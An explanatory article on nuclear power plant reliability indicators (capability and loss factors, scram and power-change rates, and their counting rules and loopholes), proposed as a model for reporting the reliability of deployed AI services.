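# Nuclear plant reliability indicators as models for reporting on deployed AI systems

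## What nuclear plants report, and why AI services are a candidate for the same treatment

Nuclear performance indicators are standard figures that plant operators calculate from their own operating records. One is the share of a plant's possible output lost to unplanned causes. Another is the number of emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. American operators agreed on their first common set in 1985, and an international set came into use in 1990. The US regulator has tracked its own figures since the late 1980s. Because the rules for calculating each indicator are fixed and shared by all plants, anyone can compare one plant with another, or with itself a year earlier.

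A service that offers a large AI model to the public resembles a power plant in some ways. It runs day and night, with occasional planned and unplanned outages, and customers who build on it would like to know which supplier fails less often.

### How a reactor runs and why it stops

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. When each round of splitting sets off another of the same size, the chain reaction sustains itself and engineers call the reactor critical. This is the normal operating state, though the word can sound alarming to outsiders. The heat turns water to steam, which drives a turbine that turns a generator.

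As the fuel burns, it becomes less able to keep the reaction going, and most plants have to shut down to replace part of it. American plants typically refuel every 18 to 24 months. The work can take as few as 10 days, according to *Status of U.S. Nuclear Outages*, from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), but it usually takes longer because operators save up repairs and upgrades for the same shutdown. The average was 32 days in 2019, down from 46 in 2012 (EIA, 2019). Operators favour spring and autumn, when people use less electricity. A plant that produces nothing in April may therefore be on schedule, so total output is a poor guide to reliability unless planned shutdowns are separated from unplanned ones.

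A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown in which rods of neutron-absorbing material go into the core within seconds and end the chain reaction. It happens either because instruments detect a condition outside the permitted limits or because an operator decides to shut down. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so the cooling systems have to keep working afterwards. A scram is the protection working as intended, but it is also a sudden disturbance that tests the rest of the plant.

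### Who collects the figures, and what prompted them

The American figures grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body that evaluates its members' plants and presses them to improve. The utilities acted partly out of self-interest. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), they had recognised that the conduct of any one of them affected all the others.

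At INPO's first workshop for chief executives, in May 1980, Pat Haggerty, who had sat on the presidential inquiry into the accident, told the executives that in their place he would not be satisfied without an "adequate, quantitative measure of the status and progress of the entire industry". INPO's chronology of what followed appears in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989), a paper that James Taylor, a senior official at the US regulator, sent to its commissioners.

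Turning that wish into a usable set of indicators took five years, and much of the work was discarding measures. An INPO task force started defining the data in January 1983, and by November 1984 INPO had a report with 45 parameters. A year later, after review by utilities, reactor suppliers and outside experts, it presented ten "overall" indicators to the chief executives and asked each utility to set its own goals for 1990. In 1988 INPO stopped drawing industry trends for the measures outside those ten, because adding them up across plants generally meant little. It also dropped several maintenance measures that didn't reflect how well plants did maintenance. An AI reporting scheme that starts with forty metrics will probably lose most of them.

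The international set came next. INPO worked with UNIPEDE, an international association of electricity producers, on common definitions, and by March 1989 they had a draft list of ten:

- unit capability factor (roughly, the share of full output that a plant was able to supply)
- unplanned capability loss factor
- unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours, meaning hours in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction
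- safety system performance
- thermal performance
- fuel reliability
- collective radiation exposure
- volume of low-level solid radioactive waste
- a chemistry index
- the rate of industrial accidents that cost working time

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant operators founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, used this list as the first draft of its own indicators. According to WANO (2019), its indicator programme began at the start of the 1990s.

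The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs an older and plainer collection, the Power Reactor Information System (PRIS). It holds monthly figures for production and lost power going back to 1970. IAEA's *What is PRIS* explains that member states nominate the people who supply the data and that the system's administrators verify each submission before using it. The agency put the whole collection on computers in 1980, according to IAEA's *The Power Reactor Information System (PRIS) and its Extension to Non-electrical Applications* (2005). People use PRIS to compare reactor types and countries, or nuclear power with other sources of electricity. Part of it is public, and Aline des Cloizeaux, who directs the IAEA's nuclear power division, told Nuclear Engineering International that it gets more than a million visits a year.

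After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) graded every plant at intervals of 12 to 24 months, and in the late 1980s its senior managers also began placing plants on a "Watch List". Being listed usually led to a shutdown of one or two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million. NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) describes the complaints: many people found the decisions subjective and hard to predict, regions treated similar plants differently, and regional administrators could overrule the senior managers. The commissioners had approved a set of performance indicators in November 1986, but the indicators did not determine what happened to a plant.

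The present Reactor Oversight Process, which began on 2 April 2000 after a six-month pilot, made the indicators a formal part of oversight. Plant operators report them every quarter, and the NRC compares each one with thresholds it set in advance. NRC's *ROP Framework* lists sixteen public indicators; those on security are confidential. Inspectors check the reported figures and examine what the figures don't cover. NRC staff recently reviewed the whole process, starting with the performance indicators, and in March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner version. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this version and other changes, some of them still proposals, together reduce routine inspection hours by 38%.

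Performance improved a great deal while plants were reporting these indicators. According to INPO, a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic scrams. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the indicators caused, because INPO was also evaluating plants, accrediting their training and circulating lessons from accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* (2000) found that several of WANO's worldwide figures were levelling off by May 2000.

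### One industry, two sets of definitions

For a while, American plants were measured by two similar sets of indicators, one from the industry and one from the NRC. In September 1989 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the NRC, arguing that slight differences between its definitions and the industry's were producing confusing and conflicting reports about performance trends. He wanted the NRC to adopt the ten international indicators.

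The NRC turned him down in its reply (NRC, 1989). Four of its eight indicators already had essentially the same definitions as INPO's, and the small numerical differences seemed to come from how each side grouped the plants. The other four would stay different because the NRC wanted early signs that a plant's safety was declining, while INPO's indicators covered both safety and economics and worked through peer pressure.

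Both sides had a point, and an AI scheme would face the same two pressures. A provider trying to reduce its downtime and a regulator looking for danger have good reason to track different indicators. But when both track the same indicator, defining it in two ways has no benefit and prevents readers from comparing the results.

### Why a file of incidents is not an indicator

An incident report describes what happened in one event, in what order and why, and what the plant changed afterwards. The NRC's 1989 reply contains an example. On 25 February 1983 operators at Salem Unit 1, in New Jersey, scrammed the reactor by hand because the water level in a steam generator had fallen too low. Investigators then discovered that the automatic scram had failed, both that day and three days earlier. Nobody had noticed the earlier failure because the operators had scrammed the reactor by hand that time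 too and the review afterwards was inadequate. It was the first failure of its kind at an American commercial reactor of that type.

A count of automatic scrams would have been zero on both days, so the incident report is far more useful for understanding what went wrong at Salem. As of 1989, the NRC required plants to report manual scrams but left them out of its indicators so that operators would not hesitate to shut down a reactor. Its current indicator includes them.

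The number of reports a station files is no use for ranking plants. American stations send INPO more than 2,000 accounts of operating experience a year, about 30 to 40 each. A station that files 40 is not necessarily worse than one that files 30, and may just be more honest. Pate objected to judging plants by their equipment failure reports for the same reason, saying it would penalise "the most conscientious reporters".

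A performance indicator avoids part of this problem by counting events under a fixed rule, so that a plant's willingness to report them matters less. The count is then divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which the event could have happened. Suppose two reactors each scram twice in a year, but the first was critical for 8,000 hours and the second, after a long repair, for only 3,500. Their incident files show the same number of scrams, but the first has a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 critical hours and the second a rate of 4. INPO accordingly runs separate programmes for event analysis and quarterly performance data.

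### What a deployed AI service consists of

The core of an AI service is a model, a very large file of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. Providers often replace models with new versions, sometimes several times a year. A serving system runs the model. Its computers and software queue incoming requests, distribute them among many copies of the model, add the provider's standing instructions, apply filters and send back the answers. Some users reach the service through the provider's own app. Others use another company's product, which sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to call another.

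A fault can arise in any of these parts. The serving system may go down and leave requests unanswered. It may also run perfectly but give materially worse answers than it did last week, because somebody changed the model or its instructions. This is a quality fault, and a reactor has no close equivalent, because a megawatt-hour from a badly run plant is as good as any other. Providers often fix a quality fault with a forced rollback, withdrawing the faulty version or setting from live use. The app may also fail while the API works, so the reporting unit, the thing a figure describes, has to be one model or product offered through one channel.

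Other differences make reporting harder for AI services in some ways and easier in others. A reactor has a rated power, so its operator can calculate lost output by subtraction. An AI service produces answers only when people ask, so its provider has to estimate how many requests would have arrived during an outage. But scrams are now so rare that one plant's rate for one year is mostly chance, while a busy AI service handles enough requests in a day to give a steady failure rate, provided somebody can tell which answers failed.

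Providers already publish some of the data that reliability indicators would need. OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep public status pages that list current and past disruptions and show uptime percentages for parts of the service. These pages fall between an incident log and an indicator, because the provider decides what counts as a disruption and when it began. Developers also publish system cards, which describe how a model did in tests around the time of its release and so resemble a reactor's commissioning tests more than its operating record.

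### Proposals to apply reliability engineering to AI

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) proposed applying two classical reliability measures to AI systems, the failure rate and the mean time between failures. The latter is the average time a repairable system runs between breakdowns. They divide an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, and list ways each can fail, along with candidate measures such as uptime, recovery time and the frequency of rollbacks. They tried the framework on status data from OpenAI and similar platforms.

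They define failure as any deviation from expected performance, so downtime includes periods when the system is running but its output is wrong, malicious or unreliable. This rightly counts quality faults, but it also makes the count depend on what someone expected, and a model that answers millions of open-ended questions constantly deviates from somebody's expectations. They also treat AI as a "better than new" system, meaning that each repair or release is supposed to improve it, while warning that every release can introduce new weaknesses. A failure rate averaged over a year may therefore cover several different versions of the system.

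A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, discusses similar ideas using the "bathtub curve", the pattern in which failures are frequent when a product is new, fall to a low, steady rate, and rise again as parts wear out. Its example of a random, mid-life failure is the Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The example fits poorly because, by the post's own account, the system had no training for jaywalkers, so the fault was in the car from the start and only the timing of the encounter was random. Nor can a failure rate be calculated from this single event without knowing how far the cars had driven. The post's call for consistent ways to collect and share data on AI failures across sectors and countries is more convincing.

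Neither proposal is a standard. The post carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not the OECD's, and Mishra and colleagues offer a framework and a research agenda. Neither has a group of operators who have agreed to report under it, as INPO's members did. The proposals also lack counting rules. Mishra and colleagues list rollback frequency as a measure in their table of failure modes, but they don't specify whether removing one setting for ten minutes counts the same as withdrawing an entire model. INPO and its review groups spent years on such questions.

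## Accounting for lost output in a nuclear plant: planned, unplanned and external

The nuclear counting rules are detailed enough that two people working from the same plant records should arrive at nearly the same percentages. The IAEA published the fullest public version, the PRIS manual, in 2005 and aligned its definitions with those of WANO and UNIPEDE. An operator works out how much electricity a reactor could have produced in a period, lists everything that reduced its ability to produce that much, and sorts those reductions by cause.

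### Fixing the reference output

Reference unit power is the highest power that a unit could keep up for a long period under average local conditions. The operator measures it where the electricity leaves the unit, after subtracting what the plant itself uses. Local conditions matter because a plant can generate slightly more when its cooling water is cold. In the IAEA's example, a unit that reached 1,000 megawatts (MW) in a test under ideal conditions has a reference power of 985 MW. An operator that has never run such a test uses the design value, with the same correction for local conditions. The figure then stays the same unless management revises it because of a design change or a new permanent authorization.

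Reference energy generation (REG) is this power multiplied by the hours in the period. A 985 MW unit has an REG of 8,628,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) for a year of 8,760 hours.

The operator then records each loss as a reduction in power multiplied by the hours it lasted. The reduction is the amount the fault would have removed at full power, even if the unit was running lower at the time. Suppose a cooling-water pump fails while the unit is running at reduced power because demand is low. The failure cuts output by 100 MW for 12 hours, but at full power it would have cut output by 201 MW. The operator records 201 × 12, or 2,412 MWh. Without this rule, the operator would record about half as much loss for the same fault, only because demand was low. However, when two problems overlap, the recorded losses can add up to more than the unit actually lost.

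### Sorting losses by control and notice

Operators first sort lost output by whether the cause was within plant management's control. Causes within its control are the plant's equipment, the performance of its staff and the way it organises work. Losses from other causes, such as drought, floods, storms or a fuel supplier's labour dispute, are external. "Coastdown", the gradual fall in power as the fuel nears the end of its useful life, also counts as external, which seems generous because management has much say over when to refuel. When a loss has both kinds of cause, the operator splits it and counts only the part within management's control against the plant.

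Losses within management's control are then either planned or unplanned. A planned loss has to meet two conditions: management scheduled it at least four weeks ahead, and management could largely control and defer its start. The second condition stops an operator from booking a repair five weeks ahead and calling it planned when the equipment could not have lasted any longer. (The NRC uses a much shorter notice period, 72 hours, when it counts sudden power changes.)

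The four-week rule makes most sense from the point of view of the grid dispatcher, who matches electricity supply to demand and needs time to arrange supply from other plants. The rule therefore uses the dates the plant agreed with the dispatcher, which may differ from those on its internal work schedule. If an outage starts early, the output lost before the agreed start date is unplanned. If it starts late, it still counts as planned up to the original end date.

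There are some exceptions. Routine tests count as planned if they belong to a regular programme, even when nobody has fixed the exact hour four weeks ahead. An outage also stays planned if the dispatcher asks to move it at short notice. In a competitive electricity market, management may move an outage to sell power when prices are better, but only if the unit could have run at full power for the four weeks before the original start date. A breakdown during those weeks isn't a valid reason to bring the outage forward. Otherwise an operator whose turbine failed in March could start April's refuelling early and avoid reporting the failure as an unplanned loss.

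Unplanned losses are either forced losses, which happen while the unit is supposed to be running, or outage extensions, which happen when a planned outage runs past its scheduled end. An extension covers the time needed to finish the original work or to repair anything the unit needs for restart. Optional work that management adds later can count as planned if it was on the schedule four weeks ahead. An overrunning outage may therefore go from planned to unplanned, then back to planned once only optional work remains.

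A reactor takes hours or days to return to full power after a shutdown, and the output lost during that time counts as planned or unplanned depending on the original shutdown. In the IAEA's example, a refuelling outage overruns by ten days and the unit then needs three days to return to full power. The output lost during the overrun counts as unplanned, but the loss over the next three days counts as planned because the unit was originally shut down for a planned outage.

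### The five indicators

Operators and the IAEA calculate these indicators from the sorted losses and express each one as a percentage.

| Indicator | Formula | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit capability factor | (REG − planned losses − unplanned losses) ÷ REG | How much of its full output the unit could have supplied, leaving aside causes outside management's control |
| Unplanned capability loss factor | unplanned losses ÷ REG | How much output the plant lost at short notice through causes within its control |
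| Forced loss rate | forced losses ÷ (REG − planned losses − outage extensions) | How much output failures cost during the time the unit was supposed to be running |
| Energy availability factor | (REG − planned losses − unplanned losses − external losses) ÷ REG | How much the unit could have supplied in practice, whatever the cause of the losses |
| Load factor | electricity produced ÷ REG | How much the unit did produce |

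The forced loss rate has a smaller denominator than the other indicators because a unit can't break down in service while it is shut for refuelling. If a plant spends half the year in a planned outage, forced losses can occur only in the other half, and dividing by the full year would make the plant look twice as reliable as it was. Load factor is also called capacity factor, which is easy to confuse with unit capability factor.

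PRIS also includes a cruder measure, the operation factor, which is the share of hours in which the unit was connected to the grid. A unit connected for 5,320 of the year's 8,760 hours has an operation factor of 60.7%, whatever its power level. A unit that ran at half power all year would score 100%. Uptime percentages on AI status pages have the same weakness.

### A worked example

A hypothetical 1,000 MW unit has an REG of 8,760,000 MWh over a year of 8,760 hours. Its refuelling outage is planned for 30 days but overruns by five. Later, a pump breaks down and the unit shuts down for four days. Over the summer, warm cooling water reduces its output by another 50,000 MWh. For simplicity, the unit returns to full power instantly after each shutdown.

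The refuelling outage is a planned loss of 1,000 MW × 720 hours, or 720,000 MWh. The overrun is an outage extension of 120,000 MWh and the breakdown a forced loss of 96,000 MWh, which makes 216,000 MWh of unplanned losses. The warm water is an external loss. The indicators follow:

- Unplanned capability loss factor: 216,000 ÷ 8,760,000 = 2.5%
- Forced loss rate: 96,000 ÷ (8,760,000 − 720,000 − 120,000) = 1.2%
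- Unit capability factor: (8,760,000 − 720,000 − 216,000) ÷ 8,760,000 = 89.3%
- Energy availability factor: (8,760,000 − 720,000 − 216,000 − 50,000) ÷ 8,760,000 = 88.7%

If the grid took everything the unit could supply, the load factor is also 88.7%. If the dispatcher asked the operator to hold back 100,000 MWh because demand was low, the load factor falls to 87.6% and the other four indicators don't change.

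The table below shows the results for the same events if the operator had recorded the breakdown as planned, attributed it to an external cause, or scheduled 35 days for refuelling from the start.

| Indicator | As recorded | Breakdown booked as planned | Breakdown booked as external | Refuelling scheduled for 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned capability loss factor | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
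| Forced loss rate | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Unit capability factor | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 89.3% |
| Energy availability factor | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

The unit produces the same amount of electricity in every column. Classifying the breakdown as planned nearly halves the unplanned capability loss factor and reduces the forced loss rate to zero. Only the energy availability factor stays the same, because it subtracts all losses. A plant with very low unplanned losses and mediocre availability may do a lot of planned work, but its classifications are worth checking.

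The last column shows a less obvious way to improve the figures. An operator that always schedules five spare days for refuelling will rarely report an extension. This doesn't improve its forced loss rate, because the formula excludes both planned outages and their overruns. For the same reason, a plant could overrun every outage by two months and still have an excellent forced loss rate, so readers need both indicators.

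The manual's example contains a mistake that could confuse anyone using it to test a spreadsheet. It gives a forced loss rate of 5.2%, but 37,892 MWh of forced losses divided by the denominator of 7,293,120 MWh is 0.52%.

### Warm water, regulators, strikes and the grid

The IAEA treats seasonal changes in cooling-water temperature as external because operators can't control them. It also ignores the extra output from unusually cold water. The operator uses past temperatures to set the average conditions behind the reference power. These conditions generally apply for the unit's whole life, with no requirement to review them. If the water gradually warms, the plant will record growing external losses each summer, but its unit capability factor will be unaffected. One could object to treating these losses as external, because the plant's designers chose the site, the depth of the water intake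 and the size of the cooling equipment, and because hot summers are predictable after several have occurred.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), which regulates Canada's reactors, avoids this argument by collecting both figures. The form in CNSC's *Unit Capability Factor* (2024) has one line for unplanned energy loss and another for unplanned energy loss including the effect of high lake temperature. If the warm water in the worked example came from a lake, the unplanned capability loss factor would be 2.5% excluding its effect and 3.0% including it. The operator has to fill in one extra line, and readers can decide which figure is fairer.

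The form leaves some doubt about which figure is official. The warm-lake line and the final loss factor are both labelled "SPI 11", while the formula underneath refers only to unplanned energy loss. Two operators could fill in the form differently and both believe they had followed the instructions. Another form, CNSC's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor*, requires a graph of the unit's power over the quarter, with the size, duration, reason and classification of every loss, so CNSC staff can reclassify the losses themselves and detect such differences.

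Shutdowns ordered by a regulator are more contentious. They count as unplanned losses if the regulator acted because of the plant's equipment or staff, which is fair, but also if it imposed the same measure on all plants of that type. An operator with a clean record may therefore have to report an unplanned loss because inspectors found a flaw at another operator's reactor. The rule is defensible, since a flaw in a shared design is in the operator's own plant too, and an exemption would hide some of the most serious losses an industry can have.

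If a government or a court keeps a working reactor shut, the IAEA counts the electricity it could have generated as available but not supplied. In principle, such a reactor could stay closed for a year and have an energy availability factor of 100% and a load factor of zero.

How a loss from a strike is classified depends on the state of the unit. If workers walk out and a unit that is able to run has to reduce power, the loss is external. If the unit then becomes unable to run because of an equipment failure or unfinished maintenance, the loss from that point counts against the plant. When a strike delays the end of an outage, the loss also counts against the plant for as long as the unit couldn't have restarted anyway. This rule is sensible, but the manual's instructions for coding outages aren't quite consistent with it. They classify strikes by plant personnel under human factors, a cause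 that belongs with unplanned outages, and reserve the external code for strikes outside the plant.

Reducing output to follow demand does not count as a loss of availability. A unit on standby for lack of demand counts as available if operators could restart it in the normal time. If they take a pump apart during standby and the unit can no longer restart, they have to record the output as lost, even though there was no demand for it.

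The IAEA's documents are inconsistent about whether limits on the grid reduce a plant's energy availability. Under the 2005 manual, a grid failure does not reduce it, because the plant itself was able to run. Under the IAEA's *PRIS-Statistics*, a user's manual from 2013, operators likewise leave such energy out of their monthly losses and enter it only in their outage records. But the IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, on the current PRIS website, lists "grid restrictions" as an example of an external constraint that makes a plant unavailable. If the grid had caused the 50,000 MWh loss in the worked example, energy availability would be 89.3% under the two manuals and 88.7% under the glossary. The difference would be large in a country with a weak grid.

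### Outage records and cause codes

Operators also send the IAEA a record of each significant outage, because the cause of lost output can't be determined from the percentages alone. The IAEA defines an outage as any period when a unit runs below its reference power, so partial reductions count as well as full shutdowns.

An outage is significant if it loses at least as much energy as the unit would produce in ten hours at full reference power. For a 1,000 MW unit the threshold is 10,000 MWh, which a complete shutdown reaches in ten hours and a 5% reduction in a little over eight days. An unplanned scram always requires a record, however short the shutdown. The IAEA prefers to receive records of smaller outages too but doesn't require them. The pump failure that lost 2,412 MWh is well below the threshold, so it raises the plant's unplanned capability loss factor but may not have an outage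 record. The records therefore don't always add up to the monthly totals.

Each record contains a start date, a duration, the energy lost, two codes and a short description. The type code begins with P for planned, U for unplanned or X for external. A second letter distinguishes full outages (F) from partial ones (P). For unplanned outages a digit follows:

- 1: a controlled shutdown or power reduction that could wait, but not for four weeks or until the next refuelling
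- 2: a controlled shutdown or power reduction that had to happen within 24 hours
- 3: an outage extension
- 4: an automatic scram
- 5: a manual scram

The cause code starts with a letter for the direct cause, such as A for equipment failure, C for maintenance combined with refuelling, L for human factors or N for environmental conditions. Four digits then identify the plant system. If the breakdown in the worked example began with a feedwater pump and operators had to shut the unit down the same day, the record would read UF2 and A32.03, where A32.03 means an equipment failure in the feedwater system. The five-day overrun would be coded UF3.

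Operators may enter only one direct cause and one system per outage, which keeps the records countable but loses a good deal of information. If a minor oil leak drips onto a hot pipe and starts a large fire that shuts the plant, the operator records the cause as fire. The written description might mention the leak, but counts based on the cause codes will not include it. When one problem leads to another, the operator files two records. For example, if an equipment failure reduces power and staff then make a mistake in responding that trips the reactor, the operator attributes the first outage to equipment and the second to human factors.

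By 2005 PRIS held more than 70,000 of these records. They are useful for identifying which systems account for the most lost output across hundreds of reactors, but the IAEA describes the coding as a statistical tool, not a root-cause analysis.

### Current values

In 2024 the world's reactors had an average unit capability factor of 84.7%, according to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor Trend* puts unplanned losses at 3.2%, so planned losses were the remaining 12.1%, nearly four times as much. Energy availability was 83.8%, which leaves about 0.9% for external losses. The IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor Trend* also gives a 2025 figure of 84.1%, the highest since the series began in 2006. The lowest was 77.4% in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

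National figures vary much more. The table combines the IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor* (2026) and *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* (2026). The last column shows planned and external losses together, calculated by subtracting the other two figures from 100%.

| 2024 | Reactors | Energy availability factor | Unplanned capability loss factor | Planned and external losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
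| United States | 94 | 92.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| China | 56 | 90.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 72.2% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| France | 56 | 71.5% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Canada | 19 | 67.8% | 4.6% | 27.6% |
| South Africa | 2 | 47.6% | 2.2% | 50.2% |
| World | 404 | 83.8% | 3.2% | 13.0% |

South Africa's two reactors lost less output to unplanned causes than the world average, yet they were available less than half the time. The United Kingdom's reactors were available far more often but had about six times the unplanned losses. Ranking these countries by availability would therefore give a different order from ranking them by unplanned losses. China's unplanned loss of 0.2% is remarkably low for 56 reactors. It may reflect very good maintenance or a difference in how operators classify losses, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

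France's unplanned losses fell from 22.5% in 2022 to 8.0% in 2024. Over the same period the world average fell from 5.6% to 3.2%, and France accounts for most of that improvement because it has about one in seven of the reactors. Figures for countries with a single reactor swing even more. Slovenia's unplanned losses were 1.6% in 2022, 8.1% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2024. The IAEA's manual recommends presenting a unit's unplanned capability loss factor over three years, which smooths out these swings and gives Slovenia a figure of 3.3%.

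PRIS's public pages have no equivalent table for the forced loss rate. Load factors are easier to find, but organisations calculate them differently. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives a world average of 83.7% for 2025, when output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh). American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* reports a median of 90.96% for American plants over three years, with each unit's design rating as the denominator. The two figures are not directly comparable, because how badly the worst plants did affects an average but not a median.

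The world load factor also depends on which reactors are counted. The World Nuclear Association leaves out any reactor that generated nothing all year, according to its *Background Information*. Nineteen Japanese reactors shut down after Fukushima had not restarted by August 2025, and PRIS lists them separately as suspended. Including them at zero would lower the figure by nearly four percentage points, assuming they are of average size.

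## Counting scrams and sudden power changes in a nuclear plant

The percentage of output a plant loses is a poor measure of how suddenly it stopped. If a 1,000 MW unit scrams and is back at full power a day later, it loses 24,000 MWh, less than 0.3% of its reference energy generation for the year, but the scram may still have strained its operators and cooling systems. American plants therefore also report separate counts of unplanned scrams, unplanned power changes, and unplanned scrams with complications.

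The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, developed the counting rules with NRC staff. The rules appear in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). In 2024 the NRC was still filing the 2013 revision with the White House budget office, which approves federal data collection.

### Calculating the scram rate

Every quarter the operator reports two numbers for each reactor: its unplanned scrams while critical and its critical hours. The rate covers the last four quarters:

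Scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

A reactor at about 80% availability runs for about 7,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of scrams in a year. A reactor that runs longer gets a rate slightly below its actual count. For example, one scram in 8,200 critical hours gives a rate of 0.85. Using the same multiplier for every plant doesn't affect comparisons between them.

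The table follows the example reactor in NEI's guideline.

| Quarter | Scrams | Critical hours | Scrams, four quarters | Critical hours, four quarters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 1997 | 0 | 1,000 | | | |
| Q4 1997 | 0 | 2,160 | | | |
| Q1 1998 | 1 | 2,136 | | | |
| Q2 1998 | 1 | 2,160 | 2 | 7,456 | 1.9 |
| Q3 1998 | 1 | 2,136 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 |
| Q4 1998 | 2 | 2,136 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 |
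| Q1 1999 | 2 | 1,751 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 |

The last rate is 6 × 7,000 ÷ 8,183, or 5.1. Most of the rise came from new scrams, but the reactor also ran for fewer hours that winter. If the four-quarter total of critical hours had stayed at 8,568, the rate would have been 4.9. Each scram stays in the figure for a year and then drops out, so the rate can improve in a quarter even if the plant is run no better than before.

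The NRC shows no rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters, because a small denominator can make the rate misleadingly high. One scram in 700 hours, for example, would give a rate of 10. The guideline gives no reason for choosing 2,400, but the cut-off may be meant to keep a single scram from pushing a reactor above 3.0, the threshold for possible extra inspections. One scram gives a rate of 3.0 at 2,333 hours and slightly less at 2,400. The operator still has to report the scrams and the hours, so the NRC can see if a reactor trips repeatedly after a long repair.

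The IAEA requires only 1,000 critical hours a year to include a reactor in its worldwide figure, which is the median of all included units.

### What counts as an unplanned scram

Any rapid shutdown of a critical reactor counts, whether by control rods, injected boron (which absorbs neutrons) or some other fast method, unless it was an intended part of a test or a normal operation. Scrams caused by equipment failures, human errors or false signals count, and so do scrams that operators start because an emergency procedure requires them.

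The table lists the main exclusions and how each could become a loophole. The middle column is an interpretation of the incentives, not a record of actual abuse.

| Not counted | Possible loophole | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams that a test or normal procedure calls for | Describing a risky job as a test | The procedure must intend the scram. If a scram was only likely, it counts |
| Scram signals and manual trips while the reactor is subcritical | Arguing about when the reactor became critical | A disturbance that starts earlier still counts if the scram comes after criticality |
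| Scrams at 35% power or less that finish a planned shutdown under normal procedures | Nursing a faulty plant down to 35% before scramming it | The shutdown can count as an unplanned power change instead |
| Shutdowns that the licence requires, if operators follow normal procedures | Putting off the shutdown until the last moment | A scram to avoid missing the licence deadline counts |
| Partial rod insertions, such as one dropped rod or an automatic power reduction | Treating a serious disturbance as a partial one | It counts if it leads to a full scram, and a large power reduction can count as a power change |
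| Shutdowns ahead of external events such as tornadoes | Blaming the weather for an equipment problem | The shutdown has to be in anticipation of the event |

The rule on licence deadlines works well because it gives operators a reason to act early. A reactor's licence limits how long it may run with certain equipment out of order. Operators who start early and shut down in the normal way avoid the scram they would have to report if they ran out of time and scrammed the reactor.

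Because of the 35% rule, the scram rate can miss equipment problems. Suppose a pump is failing at each of two plants. One crew keeps the reactor at 90% power until it scrams, while the other lowers power over several hours and then scrams the reactor at 30% to complete a normal shutdown. Only the first scram counts. This seems fair, because the gentler shutdown disturbs the plant less, but someone who reads only the scram rate would conclude that the second plant had no trouble.

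The subcritical exclusion depends more on judgement. Under the American rule, a reactor is typically critical when a licensed operator declares it so. The IAEA instead requires that the chain reaction was sustaining itself in steady operation before the scram. It also treats the reactor as critical through brief dips during a change of power, so an operator can't use one to exclude a scram.

### Power changes and the 72-hour line

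An unplanned power change is a change of more than 20% of full power that begins less than 72 hours after staff discover the abnormal condition behind it. Uncontrolled swings of more than 20% also count. The rate is calculated with the same formula as for scrams. The example reactor had eight such changes in 8,183 critical hours, which gives a rate of 6.8, above the NRC's threshold of 6.0.

The NRC tracks scrams and sudden power changes, though they are not especially dangerous in themselves, because under other conditions they could have challenged the plant's safety functions and because they may give early warning of more serious events. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020), the agency once compared its proposed indicators with its existing opinions of 17 reactors, and power changes were one of the two indicators that matched those opinions best. This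 is only moderate support for the indicator, because the opinions came from senior managers' meetings that critics had found subjective.

NEI's guideline has to deal with some odd cases:

- An operator opens a breaker by mistake and power drops by more than 20%. Hearing an alarm, the operator closes it again and power shoots back up. This counts as two events, because each change came from a separate unplanned action.
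- A power reduction ends in a scram. If both have the same cause, only the scram counts. If an unrelated fault caused the scram, both count.
- Jellyfish or ice crystals block the cooling-water intake. If this has happened before in a predictable pattern, the plant can exclude the power reduction only if it was monitoring for the problem and had a specific procedure for it, or had made a permanent modification to prevent it. A general procedure for the consequences, such as poor condenser vacuum, isn't enough.
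- The NRC waives a licence condition and lets a reactor keep running when it would otherwise have had to shut down. No power change occurs, so there is nothing to count, but the operator should mention the waiver in a comment.

Reductions that the grid dispatcher requests don't count either.

The 72-hour limit was chosen as the typical time needed to assess a problem and to prepare and approve the repair work. But whether a power change counts depends only on the time since the problem was found, "not the extent of the planning". If staff find a leak at 8 a.m. on Monday, reducing power on Wednesday counts even if they had a complete repair plan by Tuesday night. Reducing power at 9 a.m. on Thursday doesn't count, even if they did nothing before then.

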